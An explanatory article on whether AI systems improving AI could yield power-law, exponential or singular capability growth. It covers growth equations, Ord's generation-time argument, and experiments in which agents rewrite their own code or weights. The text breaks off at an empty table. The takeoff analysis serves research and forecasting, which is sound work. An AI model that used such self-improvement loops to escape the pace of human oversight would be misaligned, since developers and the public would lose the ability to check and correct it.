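# Whether recursive self-improvement and networked machine learning could produce power-law or exponential growth in AI capability

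## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do research that yields better AI systems, which then do that research better. The term covers cases where AI does a small part of the work and people do the rest, and cases where AI does everything. AI companies already do some of this by using their own models to write code and run experiments. How much this speeds up progress, and whether the speed-up compounds, are disputed. If each round of improvement helps the next only slightly, AI gets better a little faster than it otherwise would, but if each round helps a lot, capability could grow exponentially or faster.

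A related idea is networked machine learning, in which many models, or copies of one model, learn or work in parallel and share what they find. A model's skill is stored in a file, so anyone with the file and enough computing power can run another copy, whereas a person who learns something has to teach colleagues one at a time.

Put together, the two ideas give an argument with four premises:

1. Machines can do part of the work of improving machines.
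2. Once one machine has an improvement, all of them can have a copy.
3. Better machines find the next improvement sooner.
4. Computing power is available, and entry is cheap enough, for the loop to keep turning.

Therefore capability grows faster than linearly, meaning that it gains more each year than it did the year before.

Few people would dispute premise 1 as it stands, because "part" could mean a very small part. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the building of a leading model into engineering (writing code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). If AI did all of the engineering and none of the research, people would still determine how fast the work went. Premise 1 therefore depends on which of these jobs AI can do, and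 how well.

Premise 2 is safe for identical copies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist who did most to popularise the idea of recursive self-improvement, suggested in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) that advanced AIs could go well beyond copying by sharing thoughts, memories and skills directly, at a far higher bandwidth than people can manage. But in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which includes *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he judged the barriers to sharing large when the AIs differ in design. These views could both be right. The open questions are what models actually pass to each other and how much more a thousand copies achieve than one.

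The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is incomplete because "sooner" leaves out the size of the improvement. If the next improvement arrives in half the time but is a quarter as large, progress has slowed. Testing the argument therefore requires measuring how fast the methods behind AI have been improving and whether better AI outpaces the rising difficulty of finding the next idea.

Premise 4 is about material limits. Even a huge staff of AI researchers cannot run experiments without chips. Testing the premise requires knowing what happens to the loop when the supply of chips stops growing, how high the cost of entry is (the money, chips, data and staff needed to take part), and whether revenue from AI can pay for expansion. If the premise fails, the other premises could still hold, and the loop might only slow down or be limited to a few rich companies.

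The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because both a gently steepening curve and explosive growth would satisfy it. Much of the disagreement is about where between the two the real curve lies.

### Good's "unquestionably"

The argument dates back to at least 1965, when I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good (1965) mainly offered a theory of how the brain works, and guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but the paper is now best known for one paragraph. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, the machine "could design even better machines", and there would then "unquestionably"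 be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The first half of this argument follows from the definition. The second half also needs the process to repeat, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes is only implicit in Good, and it needs the gains not to shrink too fast as the process repeats, for which Good gave no argument. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better, then 2.5 percent, and so on, halving each time. Every machine in the line designs a better one, just as Good said it could, yet the line never gets more than about 21 percent better than the first machine. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the second half of the argument could fail if new ideas become harder to find or if some input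 that the machines cannot supply holds up progress.

The name came later. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "recursive self-enhancement", and the 2002 paper used "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues consider the term's exact origin unclear but think Yudkowsky plausibly coined it.

Yudkowsky also drew a distinction that Good had not, between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, something fixed works on a growing stock. In human culture, for example, knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, while the brains doing the learning stay much the same. A strongly self-improving process also improves whatever is making the improvements. He concluded that, since human history contains only the weak kind, we cannot infer from it that the strong kind will grow at least exponentially in its early stages, or at most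 exponentially later on.

The 2008 post illustrates the argument with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, which is linear growth. An owner who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets compound growth. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that AI research can compound in the same way. But Yudkowsky did not think reinvestment was enough by itself. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on its own code, but it gets one boost, perhaps 50 percent, and then never improves again. He expected real self-improving AI either to stop improving, as the compiler does, or to improve explosively, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, Hanson expected mostly a slow and gradual accumulation of improvements.

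In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) acknowledged that many people had gone on to "question Good's unquestionable". He named the quantity missing from Good's argument "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a system gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed one way to fill this gap, a "proportionality thesis" on which any increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good's argument needs this premise, but it is a substantive claim about the world that could easily be false.

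Yudkowsky illustrated the stakes with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the number is below one, any burst dies away. In Fermi's pile it was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Yudkowsky added that uranium is not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy. The comparison still shows how a tiny difference on either side of a threshold can determine whether a process dies out or grows out of control.

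### Three definitions in use

People who say that recursive self-improvement has begun, and people who say that it has not, are often using different definitions.

The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement is any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues object that this covers almost every technology in human history. The objection seems right, since smiths have always used hammers to make better hammers. Ord's definition is also broad but is limited to AI. It applies whether humans do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, whether an AI edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and whether the gains grow explosively or peter out. This works well as a name for the process because it doesn't assume an outcome, but it is useless as a forecast because nearly any observation would fit it.

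Favaro and Clark define the term much more strictly, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which Anthropic says has not happened and is not inevitable. This is a definite milestone, but it concerns who does the work, while the argument about growth is about how fast the work goes. AI could take over every job in an AI company while progress slowed, if good ideas ran out faster than AI improved at finding them. Progress could also accelerate for years with people still choosing which problems to work on. And a company might keep people in jobs that AI could already do, because of regulation or slowness to change, which is why Cunningham and colleagues separate "automatability" from automation.

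They prefer to set the term aside and ask about a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising even though human labour and computing power stay fixed. Unlike the other definitions, this one includes a test. Growth accelerates by itself if a 1 percent improvement in the methods for training AI, with nothing else changed, raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 percent. If the pace rises by less than that, growth slows unless someone adds more people or chips.

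Nobody can run that test directly, because AI companies keep adding people and chips. A steepening curve of AI progress would not prove much either, since the extra chips might explain all of it. But researchers can break the loop into links, estimate the strength of each link from data, and combine the estimates. The answer may be no, and it may change from one year to the next. An acceleration may also sustain itself for a while and then hit a bottleneck, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

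### What the links consist of

A current AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. *Training* repeatedly adjusts those weights to bring the model's output closer to a target, such as the actual next word of a text. Someone learning to cook rice on an unfamiliar stove similarly turns the heat up or down a little after each pot. Unlike what the cook learns, the model's finished weights are a file.

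All of this takes *compute*, or computing power, which researchers count in arithmetic operations or in chips. AI research uses it in three ways. Training compute is used to make the model, experiment compute to test ideas in trial runs, and inference compute to run a finished model, including one working as a researcher. The same chips can often serve more than one use, so a company that runs more models as researchers may have less compute left for their experiments.

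*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, relative to a base year. If the compute needed falls by half, efficiency has doubled. To measure it, researchers choose a target, such as the performance of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and calculate how much less compute each later year's methods need to match it. The figure can vary with the target.

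*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with three times the chips and methods twice as good has six times the effective compute. The distinction matters because new chips take factories and electricity, while a better method is only software. Ord applies a similar multiplication to AI workers. If a new version of a model does the same work on half the chips, its owner can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. Ord would call runaway growth of this sort a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, since the researchers become more numerous without becoming cleverer.

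The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input. If a café takes on 10 percent more staff and serves 5 percent more customers as a result, the elasticity of customers with respect to staff is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so one weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak, however strong the others are. For example, if 1 percent better algorithms make a model 0.5 percent more capable, and a 1 percent more capable model speeds up research by 0.4 percent, then 1 percent better algorithms speed up research by about 0.2 percent by that route.

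Capability itself is the hardest of these to measure. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, covers a narrow range of skills and stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single score. Its statistical methods come from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI explains, they allow comparisons between students who took different exams. The marks of a student who took both exams help to show which was harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes how models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks in the same way.

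The ECI scale is fixed by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability. The scores have meaning only on that scale. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum compares them to IQ scores, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. "One percent more capable" therefore has no clear meaning in ECI terms, and Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much more productive research becomes with each additional point.

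The *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, has more natural units. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes with 50 percent probability. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human two hours, though the model may finish it in a few minutes. The figure depends on which tasks METR includes.

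The choice of measure affects the shape of the growth curve. The same series of models could gain an equal number of ECI points every year while their time horizon doubled every year. Growth would then be linear in ECI points and exponential in time horizon. Any claim that AI capability is growing linearly or exponentially should therefore include the measure used.

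## Linear, power-law, exponential and faster growth

Most of the curves in this debate come from one equation, dA/dt = kA^p. A is the quantity that grows, such as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is its speed of growth. The constant k sets the overall pace. The *growth exponent* p determines the shape of the curve. If A becomes 1 percent larger, it grows about p percent faster. Whether AI progress can accelerate by itself, with human labour and compute fixed, therefore depends on whether p is greater than 1.

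Economists used equations like this long before AI researchers did. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the human population had grown at a percentage rate roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to a p of 2.

To solve the equation, put everything that contains A on one side, which gives A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate both sides. If A starts at 1 and p is anything other than 1, the result is A^(1−p) = 1 + (1−p)kt. If p is exactly 1, the left side integrates to a logarithm and A = e^(kt). With k = 1, four values of p give these curves:

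| p | A at time t | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.9 | Length of each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 2 | 2.9 | 2 times the one before |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 2.25 | 3.80 | 1.41 times the one before |
| 1 | e^t | 2.72 | 6.69 | always the same |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)^2 | 4 | 400 | 0.71 times the one before |

At t = 1 the highest curve is only twice as high as the lowest. By t = 1.9 the curve for p = 1.5 is about 60 times as high as the exponential, and at t = 2 it reaches infinity. This is possible because its infinitely many doublings take exactly 2 units of time in total. The first takes 0.59 units, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. *Singular growth* is growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held for ever.

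The singularity comes later as p gets closer to 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that A reaches infinity at t = n. A p of 1.5 gives t = 2, and a p of 1.01 gives t = 100. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives an upper bound on this time for any starting value A₀ and any k. If A grows at least as fast as the equation with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than t = A₀^(1−p)/(k(p−1)).

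### Two meanings of "power law"

When p is between 0 and 1, A follows a power law, growing as time to the power 1/(1−p). A p of 0.5 gives growth with the square of time, and a p of 0.9 gives growth with the tenth power. This growth is faster than linear and never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling, so every exponential eventually overtakes it.

Machine-learning researchers usually use "power law" in a different sense, to describe *scaling laws* that relate a model's error to the compute used to train it. The error falls as a small power of compute. If the power is 0.05, doubling the compute reduces the error by about 3 percent, and halving the error takes about a million times as much compute.

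A scaling law does not include time, so how fast the error falls depends on how fast compute grows. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, the error in the example would fall by 11 percent a year. Genewein and colleagues think that if effective compute grows exponentially, capability could grow linearly, exponentially, or at any rate in between, depending on how steeply the returns to compute diminish.

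Scaling laws have also been used as evidence against an intelligence explosion. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a LessWrong post from about 2022, argued that scaling up existing models is unlikely to cause a rapid takeoff by itself, because each further step in performance takes ever more compute and data. That seems right, but a scaling law describes what happens when developers put more compute into a fixed method, and recursive self-improvement works largely by changing the method. The post named the improvement of algorithms by AI as the area with the least evidence.

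### "Flatline or blow up"

Yudkowsky thought the growth curve of self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up". A second post, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), argued that a middle course would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. His example was Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips. Human engineers had kept it going, and he thought it would be odd if the curve stayed exponential once the improving computers were doing the research. He added that he did not mean literal growth to infinity in a finite time.

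Some readers were unconvinced, and one asked how Yudkowsky could call the middle course unlikely when he also thought the process too complicated to predict. Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems, since we can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. He thought that only a small range of speeds would look to humans like neither a standstill nor an explosion, and that there is no particular reason to expect AI to fall within it.

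The growth equation supports half of the claim. Exponential growth does require p to be exactly 1, and any higher value sends A to infinity in finite time. But A also keeps growing when p is between 0 and 1. With p = 0.5, it reaches 2,601 by t = 100 and is still rising. A flat line requires a stronger constraint, such as a ceiling or gains that halve with each round. The range of p that produces growth between these two extremes therefore does not seem narrow.

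The shape of the curve also does not determine its speed. Another reader pointed out that the growth constant in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value, with no natural boundary between fast and slow growth. Ord makes a related point about danger. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

For p above 1, every solution of the equation outgrows all exponentials and reaches infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that these two properties go together here only because the equation uses powers of A. (Ord was answering recent economic models rather than Yudkowsky, but the result bears on both.) Each small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by the speed at that point, and the sum of these times is how long A takes to reach infinity. If the speed is A^1.5, the total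 from A = 1 upwards is 2. If the speed is A log A, the total has no limit, so A outgrows every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Starting from 2, it gets to 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3.

Moravec had already found a version of this curve in 2003, and found that squaring the logarithm produced a singularity again. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred A log A because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Such growth might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers help one another a little. It requires narrow conditions, though, and Ord concedes that duplicated work or increasingly difficult ideas could easily prevent it.

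### Loops that take time

Ord's stronger argument concerns delays. The growth equation assumes that every tiny gain speeds up the next one at once. In practice, developers have to finish a better model, chip or tool before it can help with the next. Suppose that each cycle of improvement adds A^2 to A and takes one unit of time. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after any finite number of cycles. If A instead grows continuously from 1 according to dA/dt = A^2, it reaches infinity at t = 1, when the version with delays has only reached 2.

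For a loop to reach infinity, then, infinitely many trips have to fit into a finite time. Ord calls the time that one trip takes the *generation time*, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He proves that growth is singular if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- A eventually passes every level if the trips go on for ever.

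Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many trips happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If A has an upper limit, extra trips cannot take it beyond that limit. The conditions are also sufficient, because if the generation times have a finite total and A has no upper limit, infinitely many trips finish by a definite date, and A passes every level before then.

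A singularity requires both conditions, so a process without one can grow much faster in practice than a process with one. Suppose the first trip takes 1 unit of time, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and each trip multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four trips, but there is no singularity because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. Now suppose the nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. Then A reaches infinity shortly after t = 100, but after a million trips, at about t = 13.5, it has gained only about 14.

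Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds a model, but they change only a small part of what makes a model good at research and would probably soon stop producing gains. Loops that improve training methods take months, and those that develop a new technology for printing chips take decades. Shrinking doubling times are not enough to produce a singularity, because A can double faster and faster if each trip around the loop adds more, even when the trips take as long as ever. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

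### From Solomonoff's runaway to a plateau

The best-known example of a shrinking generation time comes from Ray Solomonoff, whom Genewein and colleagues credit with the first discussion of growth to infinity through AI self-improvement. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. AI researchers running on those computers then take over. Their first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, computing speed becomes infinite four years after the AI researchers take over.

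The later doublings would be too short for this to happen. The tenth would take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. In those two minutes, the AI researchers would have to design a new generation of chips, and factories would have to make and install them. Ord adds that Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital to keep going, and that physics limits how fast computers can get.

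Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) used a more detailed model with different figures. It assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Spending enlarged the artificial workforce, which in turn made each dollar buy more. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at the starting price, the model reached infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years, so cutting spending to a hundredth made the time to the singularity less than five times as long.

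Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity and took it as a sign that the equations break down as they approach it. The critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He admitted that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, this was "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought it very likely that the effective size of the scientific community could grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

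Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tested how much such results depend on their assumptions. He first assumed that computing speed grows exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge. If humans add to that stock at a steady rate, the result is an ordinary Moore's law, but if computers add to it in proportion to their speed, the result is a singularity. When he weakened the link between knowledge and speed, a singularity still appeared if total computing power grew as the square of knowledge, but growth was exponential again if computing power was proportional to knowledge. These last two cases correspond to p = 2 and p = 1 in the growth equation.

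A minimum generation time changes the outcome of the four-year example completely. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, 3 months and so on. After three years and nine months, computers are 16 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed increases 16-fold every year, compared with about 1.4-fold a year when humans did the research. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might plausibly take a similar course, with four phases:

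1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time stops falling, and growth is exponential again but at a machine pace.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

This course depends on each trip multiplying A by a constant factor. If each trip added a constant amount instead, growth in the third phase would be linear.

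Growth could stop at a ceiling below the limit of intelligence itself. Ord lists several, including what silicon chips can do, what neural networks can do with a given amount of compute, and what can be learned from the available training data. The simplest equation with a ceiling is dA/dt = kA − kA^2/K. While A is small, the second term is negligible and growth is almost exponential, but growth stops when A reaches K. Genewein and colleagues also expect growth towards a singularity to become S-shaped long before reaching it, and say that nobody knows when this would happen in automated AI research. The timing matters because a ceiling a million times the starting level would leave room for about 20 doublings.

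### How the yardstick changes the shape

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, holds that any such hypothesis must first specify which quantity will grow. In chess, for example, progress can be linear or exponential depending on the quantity measured. Skill is usually measured by Elo rating, which is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. If a chess program gains 40 points a year, its progress is linear in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent improve by 26 percent a year, which is exponential. Ord complains of papers that call progress in computer chess merely linear, when it is exponential in strength.

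Taking the logarithm of A turns exponential growth into linear growth, but it doesn't remove a singularity. If A reaches infinity at t = 2, so does log A, though less steeply. For the p = 1.5 curve at t = 1.9, A is 400 and its natural logarithm is about 6.

Other changes of measure can make an infinity disappear. A model that gets 90 percent of its tasks right fails once in 10 tasks on average, and one that gets 99 percent right fails once in 100. The average number of tasks between failures goes to infinity as reliability approaches 100 percent, but the success rate itself stays finite. Similarly, physicists took decades to establish that an infinity at the event horizon of a black hole came from their choice of coordinates.

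An infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR includes, but Ord points out that such a model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. According to Ord, METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours of human working time, and METR says that the current version of its measure cannot estimate longer horizons. Even with unlimited effective compute, AI might remain poor at work that no algorithm can grade, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

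### What a measurement can show

If growth followed dA/dt = kA^p exactly, researchers could measure p once and know the rest of the curve. Jafari and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which AI developers would estimate p from records of power use, computing resources and benchmark scores, and treat a value above 1 as a warning. But their proof that growth reaches infinity requires the growth rate to stay at or above kA^p, with p above 1, at every level of capability beyond some point. Measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached.

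For this reason Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Slow growth at one level of capability can give way to very fast growth at a higher one, or the reverse. Suppose capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Under the power equation, rising growth rates mean a singularity is coming. But if the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability will be about 310 times higher after a year and will never reach infinity. Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and a p below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also want to know whether p is rising or falling, and how far the generation time can shrink.

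When the exponent is close to 1, measurement error alone could hide which kind of growth is occurring. With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, exponents of 0.99, 1 and 1.01 give values of 2.70, 2.72 and 2.73 at t = 1. The first curve is a power law, the second is exponential and the third reaches infinity in finite time, but no existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to distinguish them at that point.

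The measured p also depends on where the scale puts zero. Jafari and colleagues treat adding a constant to every score as harmless, which is correct for whether a curve ever reaches infinity but not for a measured p. Suppose A is growing exponentially, so its true p is 1, and has reached 100. If a benchmark reports A + 100, the score is 200. A 1 percent rise in the score is then 2 points, which is a 2 percent rise in A and therefore in its speed of growth. Anyone working from the scores would measure a p of 2 and mistake exponential growth for an explosion. The ECI has an arbitrary zero like this. Algorithmic efficiency does not, because it is a ratio, so it is a much better quantity for estimating p.

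## How AI systems improve AI systems

In most methods for using AI to improve AI, a system proposes a change, runs the changed version, keeps the change if that version does better, and starts again from the improved version. Suppose an AI that fixes software bugs often fails because it loads whole files when it needs only a few lines. It could write itself a tool for opening part of a file, try the tool on 60 bugs, and keep it if more of them get fixed than before.

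Different methods change the training data, the code around a model, the model's weights or the training process. Premise 3 holds only if the improved system is also better at making the next improvement, not just at tasks such as fixing bugs.

### Self-play

An early success was self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random moves and the rules of Go. It chose each move by searching through future positions, and training adjusted its neural network to predict the moves chosen and the winner of each game. The stronger network then played the next games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi in the same way. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after about four hours,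 and gained little in the remaining five hours of training.

In self-play, the rules of the game determine who won, so results can be checked reliably, and the opponent improves exactly as fast as the player. A stronger player also produces better games to learn from, so each improvement helps produce the next. But this loop can only improve play. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a survey on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, points out that AlphaZero could not change its reward or its training procedure, which people had written in advance.

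### Self-made training data

Unlike games, most language model tasks have no rules that determine a winner, so researchers began with questions whose answers a computer can check. STaR (2022) has a model write out its reasoning for each question, then trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model fails, STaR gives it the correct answer and prompts it to write reasoning that leads there. The updated model then goes through the questions again. People still supply the questions and answers, so the model has nothing more to learn from them once it can solve them all.

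Later systems write their own questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model sets itself coding tasks and solves them, and running the code shows whether the solutions are right. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a proposer to write questions and a solver to answer them. As the solver improves, the proposer receives less reward for easy questions, which pushes it towards harder ones.

R-Zero also uses two copies of one model, a challenger and a solver, and rewards the challenger most for questions that the solver gets right about half the time. The technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, reports that this raised the average score of a model with 4 billion weights by 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 points on general reasoning. But performance fell back after a few rounds. R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. As the questions get harder,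 that answer is wrong more often, and the solver trains on its own mistakes.

SEAL, from MIT, also lets the model choose how it is trained. When it receives a new text, the model writes its own training examples and can suggest settings such as the number of passes through them. The system trains the model on this material, tests the result, and rewards training plans that worked. In an experiment on absorbing new knowledge, accuracy rose from 32.7 to 47.0 percent after two rounds of this process, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. SEAL therefore improves part of its own method of improvement. But it has to train and test a model to judge each plan, and repeated training can erase what the model learned earlier.

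### Agents that edit their own code

An AI agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model tools, manages its memory and determines what it tries next. Editing a harness costs much less than training a model and requires coding, which current models do well.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with an agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an earlier agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A separate model analysed the agent's failures and suggested an improvement, which the agent then wrote into its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change helps. Since such proofs are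 impractical, Zhang and colleagues tested each new agent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best score rose from 20 to 50 percent, an average of about 0.4 points per round. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Among other changes, the agents acquired more precise editing tools and began making several attempts at each problem and choosing the best. A human-designed agent scored 51 percent on the same tasks. It is unknown whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have overtaken it with more rounds.

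Keeping the old agents made a large difference. When the system kept only the latest working version, it reached just 23 percent, because one bad edit made all later improvements harder. In the main run, performance dropped twice in the line of agents that led to the best one.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tried to improve research ability directly. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that works on tasks such as training models and designing algorithms. Every version gets the same budget per task, so a version can score higher only by spending the money better. In eight days without human help, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that people at the authors' company, Weco AI, had developed over two years.

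The seven rewrites raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each. Two came in the first six rounds, the other five took another 79 rounds, and the last 14 rounds produced none. Two other runs produced only two and four successful rewrites. The final agent switches between several strategies, whereas the original always refined its best solution so far. It also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. On some benchmarks, this made the prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more money for new attempts.

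These gains carried over to other work. On a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the tasks used for selection, the final agent improved the forecasting model's skill score by 0.79, compared with 0.26 for the original agent and 0.40 for Weco's. However, the run was not fully recursive, because Weco's human-designed agent wrote all the rewrites. Each accepted version served only as the starting point for the next rewrite.

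### Editing weights and speeding up training

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, without training. In each session, the model could inspect its weights, write code to change them, and run itself up to 20 times to see what the changes did. The sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single chip. In the main series of eight sessions, the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew its edit in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8 percent.

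Much of that gain seems to have come from finishing more answers within the length limit. The original model often repeated itself until it hit the limit, and in one case wrote the same sentence 549 times. In an earlier session with a tighter limit, 80.5 percent of its practice answers hit the limit, but 96 percent of those it finished were correct. The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in many layers of the network, and fewer answers then hit the limit. This kind of edit is useful, but it can't improve a model further once the model finishes all its answers.

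Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, so no edited model made the next edit. If the sessions were independent, accuracy would rise across three edits by chance one time in six.

Their comparison of model sizes is more informative about feedback. With the same tools, a model with 2 billion weights made no edits, while models with 4 and 9 billion made edits that reduced their accuracy to zero. More capable models were therefore better at improving themselves, at least within this family. However, people produced the extra capability by training a larger model, and a 6.6-point gain might be far too small to have a similar effect.

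Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a version in which a language model varies the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the new programs. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models and has helped to train them. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, it made one kernel (a small program that does a basic calculation on a chip) 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent.

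These figures suggest that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The saving also doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding algorithms until Google uses the saved time to train a better Gemini. Each cycle of improvement therefore includes a full training run.

People also do a lot of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions.

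### Testing whether improvement improves

A direct test of whether a new improver is better than an old one is to give both the same starting point and the same number of rounds, and see which gets further. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, a follow-up to them, and the AIDE² experiments all included a version of this test.

The follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), addresses a limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine. An agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself, because editing itself is a coding task, but getting better at judging research papers doesn't help an agent in this way. A hyperagent therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that edits the agent in one program, which can rewrite both.

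The table gives the final scores from these comparisons. In the first three rows, the improver either stayed unchanged or improved along with the agents. In the last row, Weco's agent competed with the AIDE² agent from round 47.

| Experiment | Original improver | Improved improver | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
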